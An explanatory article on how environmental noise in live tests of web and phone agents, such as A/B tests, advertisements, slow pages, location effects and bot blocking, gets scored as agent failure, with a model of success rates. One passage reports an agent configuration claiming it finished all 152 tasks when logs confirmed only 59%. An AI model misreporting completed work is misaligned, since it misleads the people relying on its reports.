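# Environmental noise in live tests of software agents, and how it is mistaken for agent failure

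## What is a live evaluation of a software agent?

A software agent is a program, built on an AI model, that operates an app or website by reading the screen, clicking, tapping and typing to carry out a request made in plain language. Researchers and companies measure agents by counting how many tasks they complete from a fixed set, called a benchmark. In a live evaluation, the agent does those tasks on the real product that customers use, such as Booking.com or Amazon. Papers also call this testing "online" or "in the wild".

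Real products change from one hour to the next. Between two attempts at the same task, a site may load slowly, show a different advertisement, block the session, or put the visitor into an A/B test, in which a company shows different users different versions of its product. Any of these can make an attempt fail, and a benchmark that records only success or failure will count the failure against the agent. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with: the app, its servers, the user account, the network and the device. Environmental noise is variation in the environment, between runs of the same task, that is not part of the task. A single instance, such as a pop-up or a page that timed out, is called a disturbance.

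### One task, from instruction to score

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used live benchmarks, with 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. One task is to find a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning for 1 to 4 January 2024.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. This run starts with a browser open at Booking.com and then proceeds in a loop. The agent receives a screenshot on which a script has drawn numbered boxes around the buttons, links and text fields. The underlying model produces a brief line of reasoning and then one action: click a numbered element, type into one, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, or answer. The browser executes the action, the site responds, and the agent receives a new screenshot. For the Bali task, the agent types the destination, pages through a calendar to January, sets filters and reads the results.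 The run ends when the agent answers or has used 15 steps. Closing a pop-up or waiting for a page uses a step, so even a disturbance the agent handles perfectly leaves it fewer steps for the task.

He and his colleagues also write the loop as two functions. At step *t*, the model M turns the context cₜ (the instruction plus what the agent has seen and done so far) into an action, aₜ = M(cₜ). The environment E then turns the current screen and that action into the next screen, oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). On a live site, E is not a fixed function, although the notation makes it look like one. The same click on the same screen can lead to different pages on different days, depending on things inside the company's servers that neither the agent nor the tester can see.

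The paper includes screenshots of a run much like the Bali one. The agent was asked to find the cheapest room in Jakarta for three nights from 1 January, and it answered OYO 3755 Sweet Home, at US$14. Hotel prices change, so a benchmark designer could hardly have fixed that answer in advance. Only 22.3% of the WebVoyager tasks have what He and colleagues call a "golden" answer, a full list of correct responses that should stay correct for a while. The others have "possible" answers, which are examples of a correct response.

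A verifier, which can be a person, a script or an AI model, has to judge each run from its trajectory, the record of its screenshots, actions and final answer. He et al. used human judges for their main results and tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as a substitute. The prompt limited GPT-4V to two verdicts, SUCCESS and NOT SUCCESS, and instructed it to rely on the screenshots wherever the agent's answer contradicted them. Its verdicts matched the human ones in 85.3% of cases when it received every screenshot, and in 75.3% when it received only the last. A yes-or-no judgment of whether the user's goal was achieved is called an outcome score.

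The instruction to distrust the agent's own report is sensible. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on mock websites that log every meaningful event, such as an item being added to a basket. One agent configuration reported that it had finished all 152 tasks, but the log confirmed only 59% of them.

The last step is to calculate the success rate, which is the share of runs that the verifier scored as successful. The WebVoyager agent's rate was 59.1% across all sites and 43.2% on Booking.com. Each site has only 40 to 45 tasks, so one blocked session on Booking.com would move that site's rate by more than two percentage points.

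### Recorded screens, resettable apps and live apps

Live testing is one of three common ways to evaluate a software agent. Early benchmarks used stored screens from a person's demonstration instead of working apps, and checked at each step whether the agent chose the same action as the person. The screens never change, so the environment adds no noise, but the test can mark an agent as failing when it takes a valid route that no annotator recorded. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchase completed this way. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a cache of a dynamic website is always incomplete, so the agent cannot explore and has to follow the recorded path.

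In the second arrangement, the agent works in a functioning app that the tester can reset to a known state before each run. The standard example on phones is *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), which has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. Everything runs on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, in this case a Pixel 6 with Android 13. Each open-source app stays at a fixed version. Every task starts with the emulator's clock set to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so a phrase like "next Tuesday" always means the same date. Each task has its own code for setting up the starting state, checking success and clearing up afterwards. The check seldom depends on how the screen looks. For example, if the task was to text a certain number, the code searches the phone's message database for that message.

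This control makes the tests less realistic. AndroidWorld uses only apps that need no login and keep their data on the device, such as Simple Calendar Pro. That rules out most of what people do on a phone, including banking and ordering food. Some groups therefore build simulated apps, whose content and state the evaluator controls. Feng and colleagues made 17 of them, modelled on products such as WhatsApp and Booking.com.

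The third arrangement is the live evaluation. Examples include WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real Android devices with 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps.

### Why test on the real product?

He and colleagues list floating advertisements, pop-up windows and constant updates as difficulties of the open web. They chose it anyway because it matches real use and because they think a good agent should be able to adapt to such things. Xue and colleagues also argue that a test should come as close as possible to how people will use the agent. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence WebVoyager* that real sites are full of elaborate date pickers, endlessly scrolling lists and embedded third-party content, much of which simulated sites leave out. An agent could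 therefore do well on a simulated site and then fail on an ordinary booking page.

The other, practical reason is that outsiders cannot read a commercial app's databases or obtain its code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, in which an agent may state that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. AndroidWorld can inspect the outcome directly. A tester on a live commercial app can usually see only the screens, and cannot copy the app's hidden state to replay a run from the same point. A faithful replica is also hard to build. According to *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that reconstructs websites for testing, commercial sites are too large to rebuild in full, and a replica that looks right may still have the wrong search or booking logic.

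Live web benchmarks test agents on pages that look and behave realistically, but their tasks are much less representative of what people do online. WebVoyager leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark covering 108 live websites, excludes real purchases and anything that depends on private account data.

Developers still rely on live evaluations. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents a family of agents that operate a computer, reports results from live websites but notes that daily changes to the sites make reproducible comparison difficult. *Back to Basics* (October 2026) also uses live sites, after removing tasks that were out of date or that no agent could complete from the testers' network.

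### Four things behind every score

A success rate looks like a property of the agent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, treat it as the output of a function with four inputs:

Scoreᵢ(t) = f(Taskᵢ, Agent, Environment, Scorer)

Here *i* is the number of the task, *t* is the number of the run, and the scorer is the verifier. For the hotel task the four inputs look like this:

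| Input | In the hotel task | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction, the dates, the start page | Wording; the dates a tester substitutes for expired ones |
| Agent | The AI model and the program that passes it screenshots and executes its actions | The words the model samples; the model version; the step limit |
| Environment | Booking.com, its servers, the account, the network, the browser | Page versions, prices, advertisements, speed, blocking |
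| Verifier | A human judge, a script or an AI model | Strictness; how many screenshots it receives |

Each input can change a score on its own. In WebVoyager, three AI models judged the same agent, and its success rate was 55.1%, 57.1% or 63.0% depending on which model was the verifier. The task can also change the score. AndroidWorld fills in task details such as names and dates at random from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. With three different seeds, the same agent had success rates of 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on an emulator that started each task from a controlled state.

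In Mustahsan and colleagues' formula, the environment has no index *t*. They attribute the variation across runs to the model's random sampling, although elsewhere in the paper they also list slow responses, rate limits and unstable services as sources. For a live app the environment needs its own index, because a site such as Booking.com changes between run 1 and run 2. The effects of the inputs are also hard to separate in practice. Mustahsan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per question in their experiments and recorded every timeout as a wrong answer, reasoning that a user would experience it as one. A timeout caused by a slow server therefore counts the same as an error by the agent.

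Some of the variation comes from the agent. A language model produces text by sampling each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same screenshot can lead to different clicks. A setting called temperature controls how random this sampling is. He and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a lot of variation. Setting it to 0 makes the model pick the most probable word each time, but may not remove all variation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes test websites where the same action in the same state always produces the same next screen, and notes that commercial models may still vary because of what happens on the provider's servers. Rawles and colleagues ran the same AndroidWorld tasks 20 times with identical details and got different results, which they attribute to the model.

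In those two cases the environment did not change, so any variation in the results had to come from the agent. A live evaluation doesn't allow that inference. When the agent finds a Bali hotel on one run and misses it on the next, both its sampling and the website have changed.

### Noise, bias and drift

The main disturbances on live apps are these:

- An A/B test gives one run a version of the page that another run does not get.
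- Advertisements and recommendations change which items appear, and where.
- Pop-ups and cookie banners cover the control that the agent needs.
- Slow pages leave a half-loaded screen or exhaust the time limit.
- CAPTCHAs, rate limits and login walls stop the session.
- The visitor's location changes a site's language, layout or content.
- An account carries a cart or a search history from one run into the next.
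- Servers fail for a few minutes and then recover.

Repeating a run helps if disturbances are random. When the runs are independent, the scatter in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Often they aren't independent. According to Anthropic's guide, runs that fail because of one shared limitation in the environment provide evidence of only a single event.

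Environmental bias shifts scores in the same direction on every run, so repeating the test doesn't remove it. For example, a tester in Europe may see a cookie banner on every run, while a tester in the United States never sees one. Noise and bias can overlap, because most disturbances can only lower scores. Suppose an agent would find the hotel in 70% of undisturbed runs, and a CAPTCHA ends one run in ten at random. Chance determines which runs fail, but the average over a thousand runs will be near 63%, and more runs won't bring it back to 70%.

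Drift is lasting change in an app or its content over weeks or months. Xue and colleagues randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. The Bali task became outdated for a simpler reason, since nobody can book a room for January 2024 any more. Akkil and colleagues counted over 75 WebVoyager tasks with similar fixed dates. In their replacement task, the stay begins 20 days after the test date, which keeps the number of calendar pages the agent must click through roughly constant.

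Sui and colleagues describe the success rates in AndroidDaily as a snapshot because of drift, but maintain that comparisons between models tested in the same period remain meaningful. That is reasonable with respect to drift, but it also assumes that pop-ups, slow pages and A/B tests affected every model about equally. With only one scored run per task, their results can't be used to estimate how equal those effects were.

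## How do A/B tests, advertisements and slow networks change what an agent meets?

Two agents tested in the same week can work on different versions of the same app. How much the versions differ depends on what triggers each change. A site usually assigns each visitor one A/B variant and keeps it, while an advertising network picks a new advertisement every time a page loads. A system that blocks automated browsers may keep blocking them for months.

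### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a site randomly assigns each visitor to the current version of a page, called the control, or to a changed version, called the treatment. Visitors who return get the same version again, as Kohavi and Longbotham explain in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023). Companies want people to have a consistent experience, and they usually measure results per person, such as the number of visits each user makes.

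A site needs an identifier to recognise a returning visitor, which can be the account if the visitor has logged in. Many sites without a login use a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for the site. On these sites, a person who switches browser or device, or deletes cookies, looks like a new user. The same happens when a tester opens a fresh browser for every run, so the site randomly assigns a variant again each time. An agent that works in one logged-in account normally keeps its variant for as long as the test lasts.

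Suppose half the visitors to a hotel site see a calendar that an agent handles in 80% of runs, and the other half see one that it handles in 50%. If each run uses a fresh browser, the agent will meet both calendars, its average will settle near 65%, and the A/B test acts as noise. An agent that uses the same account for every run sees only one of the calendars, so its average settles at either 80% or 50%, and more runs won't reveal the other figure. Two equally good agents, each with its own account, could therefore differ by 30 percentage points.

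Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). A typical test lasts between three days and three months, so an agent tested in January and again in June will mostly meet different ones. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 a year. If each lasted two weeks, about 960 would be running at any moment, though many would not affect a given visitor. For example, Kohavi and Longbotham describe a change to the checkout process that affects only the 10% of visitors who start checking out. An agent told to buy something starts checking out on every successful run, so it meets more checkout tests than the average visitor does.

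Outsiders can rarely see which tests a site is running. Optimizely, which sells A/B testing as a service, was an exception because its script contained a readable list of each customer's experiments. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman used a January 2016 crawl of the 100,000 most popular sites and found the script on 3,306 of them. Those sites had about 51,471 experiments in total, with an average of 2.4 variations each. The count is old and covers only one supplier's tests on home pages, so it can't show how common A/B tests are today.

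Many of those experiments, such as news sites' tests of headlines, would hardly affect an agent. But a fitness-tracker company showed some visitors a "learn more" button and others a "buy now" button. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a collection of 318 past website experiments, includes changes to navigation, forms and checkout, the parts of a site an agent has to operate. The new version won in only 137 of the 318. Companies tend to drop versions that don't win, so an agent can fail on a page that never becomes part of the permanent product.

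Since the agent gets a new screenshot at each step, it can often find a button that has moved. It can fail when it relies on something besides the screenshot, such as its training or a plan saved from an earlier run. For example, a model that learned in training to expect a "Reserve" button on a hotel page may report that the room is unavailable when the button now reads "See options". Some layouts also put a control behind an extra menu, which uses up steps.

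On the mock websites that Emelyanov and his colleagues built for WebPageBench, the outcome of a task can depend on a single control. In one version of a train-booking task, the agent can pick the departure date with one click on a pop-up calendar. In another, it has to convert "4 October 2026" into the numeric format that a date field requires. If it swaps the day and the month, it will search for trains on 10 April, even if it does everything else correctly.

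A renamed button can also make the verifier reject a correct run. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 80 Chinese phone apps and scores the runs with rules about the text on the screen. One task is to change a profile picture on the video app Bilibili to a random one. The rule requires the agent to tap an element labelled "Avatar" or "Change Avatar" and another labelled "Shuffle". If an A/B test renamed "Shuffle", an agent could change the picture correctly and still fail.

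No one has published a measurement of how much real A/B tests change agents' success rates. WebPageBench could measure something close to it, since 82 of its tasks copy other tasks with exactly one control changed. Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap, the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the copies, but their published results don't separate the two groups. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in six styles, most of them from different eras of the web, and found that agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Some versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and others reduce it to an unlabeled icon. Two variants in an ordinary A/B test usually differ much less. The companies that run the tests could settle the question, because they record which visitor got which variant.

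### Advertisements

A website usually sends a page with an empty slot for an advertisement and a script from an advertising network. As the page loads, the script requests an advertisement from the network, and advertisers' software bids for the slot in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. The winner's content then loads into the slot, often inside an iframe, which is a separate page embedded in the first. Which advertisement appears, and when, depends on who is bidding and how quickly they respond. If the agent reloads the page, it may get a different advertisement, or the same one a second later than before.

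Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026), in *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, loaded two pages on each of 18 popular sites three times, with a fresh browser each time and two seconds between loads. One page on a site for software developers made 421 network requests on one load and 1,123 on another. They attribute the difference to the timing of advertising auctions. A plain forum page made six requests every time. The sites with the most advertising varied the most. In the tests for *adPerf* (2020), about 80% of leading news sites and 40% of leading sites in general carried advertising.

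An overlay is an advertisement that sits on top of the page. If it covers a button that the agent tries to click, the click lands on the advertisement and may open the advertiser's website. An interstitial fills the screen between two pages, so an agent that clicks "Search" gets an offer instead of the results. Both kinds appear in the agent's screenshot, and the agent can usually close them if it recognises and hits the close icon. In the pop-ups that Wu and colleagues insert into their tests, only a tap on the close icon works.

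A banner that loads late is harder to deal with, because the screenshot doesn't show it. The harness is the program that takes the screenshots and carries out the agent's actions. Suppose it captures the screen when the "Search" button is 400 pixels from the top of the page. During the five seconds the model takes to respond, a banner 90 pixels high appears above the button and pushes it down to 490. The click still goes to 400 and hits whatever is there now, even though the agent chose correctly from the screenshot it had.

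Some agents choose an element from a list of everything on the page, and the browser finds it at the moment of the click. These agents can follow a button that has moved, although an overlay may still cover it. A banner that loads late can therefore lower the score of an agent that clicks on coordinates without affecting one that chooses from a list, even when both run on the same model.

Advertisements can also affect an agent's answer. If a sponsored hotel takes the top place in a list sorted by price, an agent that reads only the first result may report it as the cheapest.

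### Slow pages

An agent sees a page only as it was when the harness captured it. After each action, the harness has to determine when the new page is ready. It can wait for a fixed time, which will sometimes be too short, or it can wait until the page stops sending network requests. When Mughal and colleagues screened 30 popular sites, six had still not stopped after 90 seconds. A harness that waits for requests to stop therefore needs a time limit, after which it takes a screenshot of whatever is on the screen.

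Suppose the agent needs a hotel room for two guests. It taps the plus sign next to "1 guest", but the next screenshot still shows one guest because the server hasn't responded, so the agent taps again. Both taps then register, and the agent searches for a room for three. Wu and colleagues list repeated actions as one of four common kinds of noise on phones, and say they often come from waiting too briefly after an action. WebPageBench would mark this run as a failure because its verifier compares the final quantity with the one in the task.

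A screen can also stay unchanged because the phone never carried out the tap, which is another of the four kinds. The agent should then tap again, whereas after a slow response it should wait. The two situations can produce identical screenshots, so the agent has to guess or use a step to wait and find out.

Agents can also give up on an approach that would have worked. If nothing seems to happen after a click on "Search", the agent may decide the button doesn't work, go back, and lose the dates it has entered. If the results page has loaded its layout but not yet its hotels, the agent may answer that no hotel matches. Someone reading the trajectory would see an empty page and an agent that reported it accurately.

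A/B tests and advertisements can also slow pages down. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which the treatment gave advertisements extra links. The change raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year but also made pages load more slowly.

### Accounts and locations

Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem of account state with two cases from commercial phone apps. In the first, the same search box offers different suggestions at different times or on different devices. One agent may be able to tap the product it wants after typing a few letters, while another has to type the whole name or picks a slightly wrong suggestion. In the second, the shopping cart is available in one environment but not the other, so a task that depends on the cart isn't the same test for both agents.

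Agents change the account as they work, and those changes remain for the next run. In the apps that Wu and colleagues use, a saved company address lets every later run skip entering it, and a "senior mode" for older users alters the whole interface until someone turns it off. A daily sign-in can't be repeated on the same day. After each round of testing, another agent runs 255 reset tasks to undo such changes. It succeeds more than 90% of the time, which could still leave up to about two dozen changes in place for the next round.

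Companies also choose what to show based on who the visitor seems to be. Reisman found that the fitness-tracker company had aimed its "learn more" and "buy now" experiment at six internet addresses labelled as spending more than $1,000. A networking software company kept a list of "Countries that are Likely to Pay". Two charities varied the donation amount pre-filled on their forms. An agent asked to give $20 has to notice and replace that amount, and its chance of making a mistake may depend on the pre-filled amount.

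Location has some of the clearest effects. Akkil and colleagues give three examples from the sites in WebVoyager:

- ESPN, a sports site, may use an entirely different layout depending on the visitor's location, and may show or hide sections such as the NHL on its home page.
- Amazon changes its language.
- Sites may have to show visitors in the European Union a cookie banner, which an agent developed elsewhere may never have met.

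The time zone also matters, since one task asks for locksmiths that are "open now". These environmental biases become visible only when testers in different places compare results, which is seldom possible. Akkil and colleagues list 11 published WebVoyager results but could find the testing location for only three, two from India and one from the United States.

How an agent handles a cookie banner affects what it meets next. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) logged an agent's clicks on 445 popular sites. The agent often accepted cookies, and additional third-party scripts then loaded. An agent that clicks "Accept" to dismiss the banner may therefore encounter more advertising than one that clicks "Reject".

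### How much do repeated visits differ?

The largest measurement comes from privacy research. *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups* (Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2023) compared what five Firefox browsers in Germany loaded when they visited the same pages at roughly the same time. On the about 200,000 pages that all five reached, only 52% of the elements, such as images, scripts and iframes, appeared in all five browsers, and 24% appeared in just one.

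Some of that came from the set-up, since one browser was an older version and another never scrolled. But two of the five were identical, and even they could get noticeably different results. Content from outside companies varied more than the site's own. Demir and colleagues measured similarity as the number of elements two visits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.88 for the site's own elements and 0.76 for those from outside companies.

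Load failures also differed between browsers. Each of the five browsers failed to load about 11% of pages, and all five succeeded on only 55%. If the failures were independent, all five would succeed on 0.89⁵, or about 56%, of pages, so most failures seem to have affected only one browser. When an agent fails because a page won't load, the cause may just be chance.

Other studies have had to work around the same variation. *A comparison of web privacy protection techniques* (2017) needed ten loads of yahoo.jp, an unusually variable site, to bring the relative standard error of the request counts below 5%. *Parallel Performance-Energy Predictive Modeling of Browsers* (2020) tested browsers on recorded web pages, because advertising networks and A/B tests can make even consecutive requests differ. Some of the variation arises in the browser, where a page's scripts draw random numbers. To remove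 it, *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019) replaced the browser's random-number function with one that always gives the same sequence.

These studies all count requests or page elements, many of which are invisible trackers, so an agent that works from screenshots would notice only some of the differences. The only direct measurement on agents comes from *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark on live websites. Two models repeated the evaluation three times at temperature 0, and the averages varied little, with a standard deviation between rounds of at most 1.4 percentage points.

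That is reassuring for averages over large benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about single tasks. Even if every task's outcome were a coin flip, the average in the largest rounds, which have 2,524 tasks, would have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. Three rounds from one place also would not reveal an environmental bias.

### Bot detection

Many sites try to keep out automated visitors, which include software agents. Detection systems examine the browser's fingerprint (the combination of settings and features it reveals to a site), behaviour such as mouse movement, and the network the visit comes from.

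Sakib and colleagues measured how often 2,000 popular sites denied their browsers' page requests between July and October 2026. The browsers tried to visit up to ten pages on each site, and the researchers counted a "Forbidden" or "Too Many Requests" response as a denial. On the first page, the denial rate was similar for all the set-ups. On later pages, it rose for browsers controlled by Playwright, a standard automation tool. The rise largely disappeared when the researchers switched to Patchright, a version of Playwright modified to be harder to detect. Faking the browser's fingerprint or simulating mouse movements didn't prevent the rise.

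Checking that a site's home page opens doesn't show that the agent can complete the task, because the site may block it several pages in, after it has entered the dates and set the filters. The automation tool can also change the score, so a developer who switches tools may see an improvement that has nothing to do with the model. The study probably undercounts blocking, because it leaves out sites that refuse a visitor with a different status code or an ordinary-looking page.

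Some sites refuse automated browsers from the start. Mughal and colleagues screened 30 sites, and five blocked their browser even though it used a home internet connection and had its most obvious sign of automation switched off. The five were two social media sites, a marketplace, a review site and a property site.

Blocking is partly random. Akkil and colleagues report that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary show CAPTCHAs or deny access only intermittently, and testers have different rules for scoring those runs. But blocking mainly biases the results, because it singles out automated visitors, so tests underestimate how well the agent would do on a site that let it in. More runs can worsen this bias, because sites return "Too Many Requests" based on the number of visits, and a tester who repeats every task ten times from one address makes ten times as many visits.

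## Why are failures caused by the environment scored as the agent's?

Suppose a hotel site stops responding while an agent is looking for a room in Bali. The agent waits and repeats the search until it runs out of steps, without giving an answer. The benchmark records a zero, the same score it gives an agent that picks a hotel in the wrong country. The evidence that would distinguish the two runs is lost in stages, first on the site's servers and finally when people label the failures.

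### How the cause disappears

A company's logs may show that its search service failed at 14:05 and that the agent was in the treatment group of an A/B test of the calendar, but the tester sees only the resulting page. If the agent fails with a calendar that only half the visitors see, the trajectory doesn't identify the variant, so the agent appears unable to operate a calendar. A tester who repeats the task in a fresh browser may get the other calendar, see the agent succeed, and attribute the difference to the model's random sampling.

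According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), developers may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect, chance in the model's sampling, a condition in the environment or some combination of these. On a live app, they can't replay the run to find out.

The verifier may have even less information than the tester. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compares what different verifiers receive. WebVoyager's verifier gets screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of the agent's actions. Online-Mind2Web's verifier gets the actions and a selection of screenshots, but not the final answer. When a click leaves the screen unchanged, the verifier, like the agent, has trouble telling a missed click from a slow server.

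*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, measured how much a verifier gains from evidence beyond the agent's actions and last screenshot. Its verifier also uses the addresses the agent visited and a filtered list of the requests its browser sent. These show, for example, which search terms and filters the site received. The verifier's verdicts matched human ones in 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier verifier running on the same AI model. But it can still only return success or failure, so the published score doesn't show a server fault even if the requests contain signs of one.

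A disturbance can also occur long before its effect becomes visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. In the 88 runs where they could measure the delay, the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible another two-thirds of the run later. Most of those faults were the agents' own, but a fault in the environment can have the same delayed effect. If a page reloads at step 3 and resets the dates, the agent may report a wrong price at step 14. A verifier that concentrates on the last few screenshots will find the wrong price but miss the reload that caused it.

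### Time limits and outdated answers

Limits on steps and time turn delays into failures. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition based on WebRetriever. It had 80 steps and 1,800 seconds for each task, or 22.5 seconds per step if it used them all, and the time often ran out first. If the model needs 12 seconds per step and the site needs 6, for example, the agent can take all 80 steps with six minutes to spare. If the site slows to 15 seconds, the agent gets only 66 steps and can't finish a task that takes 70, even though every screenshot may still look normal.

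The competition also limited the time for each whole evaluation. Han's first entry had finished only 79 of the 100 tasks when time ran out, and it scored 31. The second finished 97 and scored 41. Han estimates that about 7 of the 10 extra points came from finishing more tasks. One of the changes in the second entry was a better way of distributing tasks among parallel workers, which has nothing to do with how well the agent uses a website.

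When a run exceeds its step budget, the cause is hard to infer from that alone. Rosset and colleagues split 1,302 human-labelled runs by whether they had exceeded their budget. Of the 707 that had, 6.2% succeeded, compared with 52.4% of the 595 that the agent ended itself. Slow or disrupted pages use up steps, but so do difficult tasks and confused agents, and the label "over budget" does not distinguish between them.

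An agent can also do everything correctly and still fail because the reference answer is wrong. For the WebRetriever tasks that ask for a specific answer, Dong and colleagues required stable historical data from authoritative sources and had people confirm the answers. Han nevertheless found that 13 of the 100 public tasks of this kind had answers that didn't match the live site. In some cases, the site had updated its data. In others, the reference used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20, so the task could have been faulty from the start.

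Checking the agent's answer against the live page removes the need for a stored answer, but the page can change between the run and the check. *CAP* lists this as a weakness of its verifier, which opens web pages to confirm the agent's claims. If a hotel raises its price in the meantime, a price the agent copied correctly will look invented.

### Labels that leave out the cause

Human reviewers can miss the cause too. Some of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied come from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs in which reviewers labeled the agent they held responsible for each failure. The collection includes 58 runs by a team in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs others, such as a web surfer and a coder. In 26 of the 58, the AI provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those 26, the program running the test then printed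 a final answer that no agent had produced.

Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in 4 of these 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21. Some of the agents may have made real mistakes before the crash, so some of the labels may be correct. But the annotators could only name an agent, so they couldn't record that a filter ended the run. The count of crashes is reliable because Wang and colleagues found them by searching the raw logs for the error message.

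Broad failure categories can also cause environmental failures to be counted as the agent's. *BrowserArena* (2025), which tests agents on real websites, lists CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners among its "agent failure modes". It is reasonable to blame an agent for failing to close an ordinary banner, but CAPTCHAs are designed to keep programs out. A reader who sees only the category total can't tell how many failures came from each.

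### A model of the success rate

A simple model shows how a success rate combines the agent's ability with its luck. It has three quantities:

- *c* is the chance that the agent succeeds when there is no disturbance.
- *q* is the chance that a disturbance occurs during a run.
- *r* is the share of otherwise successful runs that survive a disturbance.

A run can succeed without a disturbance, which has probability c(1 − q), or in spite of one, which has probability cqr. Adding the two gives the success rate S:

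S = c[(1 − q) + qr]

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of undisturbed runs. Its developers test it in a week when 25% of runs are disturbed, and only 20% of the disturbed runs that would otherwise have succeeded still do. Its success rate is 0.80 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.64. Agent B succeeds in only 70% of undisturbed runs and handles disturbances equally badly, but its developers test it in a week when only 10% of runs are disturbed. Its success rate is 0.70 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 0.644, slightly higher than A's.

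Agent A is better by 10 percentage points when nothing interferes, yet B scores slightly higher. If both had been tested in the worse week, A would have scored 64% and B 56%.

The published score can't reveal this, because S is one number and the model has three unknowns. All of these combinations produce a success rate of 64%:

| Success without disturbance (c) | Chance of disturbance (q) | Share that survive (r) |
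|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | any value |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |

An agent that scores 64% could be a mediocre agent on a site that rarely causes failures, or a perfect agent on a site that makes 36% of its runs fail. More runs would make the score more precise, but would not show how many of the failures the site caused.

Knowing c wouldn't be enough either. The expression in brackets equals 1 − q(1 − r), so q and r affect the score only through the product q(1 − r), the share of otherwise successful runs that disturbances ruin. This product is 0.20 whether 25% of runs meet a disturbance and the agent recovers 20% of the time, or 40% meet one and it recovers half the time. A developer would want to know which case applies, since only the first agent is bad at recovering.

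The tester could separate the three quantities by recording which runs had a disturbance. Suppose agent A does 1,000 runs and the log marks 250 of them as disturbed. The agent succeeds in 600 of the 750 undisturbed runs and 40 of the 250 disturbed ones. Then:

- q = 250/1,000 = 0.25
- c = 600/750 = 0.80
- cr = 40/250 = 0.16, so r = 0.16/0.80 = 0.2

A benchmark that reports only 640 successes in 1,000 runs leaves out the numbers needed for this calculation.

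The calculation depends on disturbances affecting easy and hard tasks equally often, but longer tasks are usually harder and also more likely to be disturbed. The undisturbed runs would then include too many easy tasks, and 600/750 would overstate c. It also leaves out disturbances that help the agent, such as an A/B test that can give it a simpler page. Many disturbances, such as a different version of a button, are hard to mark in a log because the tester doesn't know they occurred.

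### What went wrong in 100 live tasks

Han sorted the 100 public WebRetriever tasks by the best result that the agent had achieved on each:

| Best result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 55 |
| Reference answer outdated or based on a different definition | 13 |
| Site unreachable from Han's network | 16 |
| Structural obstacle, such as an image CAPTCHA or an answer spread over several pages | 6 |
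| Agent unable to handle an embedded frame, chart or control | about 4 |
| Agent didn't find the path or made a wrong decision | 3 |

Only about seven failures, those in the last two rows, are clearly the agent's errors. Outdated answers and unreachable sites account for 29 failures. Without those 29 tasks, the agent has 55 correct answers out of 71, so its success rate rises from 55% to about 77%. In the model, q = 0.29 and r = 0, since no run could earn credit on those tasks, which gives 0.55 = 0.775 × 0.71.

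The 77% is based on the best result for each task across all of Han's runs, so it doesn't estimate how often the agent works. If the agent failed a task four times and then solved it, the breakdown counts the task as correct and omits the four failures. Han also reports that 41.7% of individual attempts succeeded, excluding unreachable sites and attempts affected by a particular bug in handling the model's output. Many of these attempts used earlier versions of the agent, but the gap between 41.7% and 77% suggests that the breakdown leaves out a lot of agent errors.

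The groups are also approximate, and some tasks belong to more than one. If five tasks had both an unreachable site and an outdated answer, removing the two groups would exclude only 24 tasks, and the rate would be 72%. Han both built the agent and classified its failures, and no one else classified them independently.

The 29 tasks may also differ from the other 71. A site that blocks foreign visitors or suspected bots may be harder to use even once the agent gets in. Sites that were unreachable from Han's network may have worked from other networks, so another tester could get a different breakdown with the same agent.

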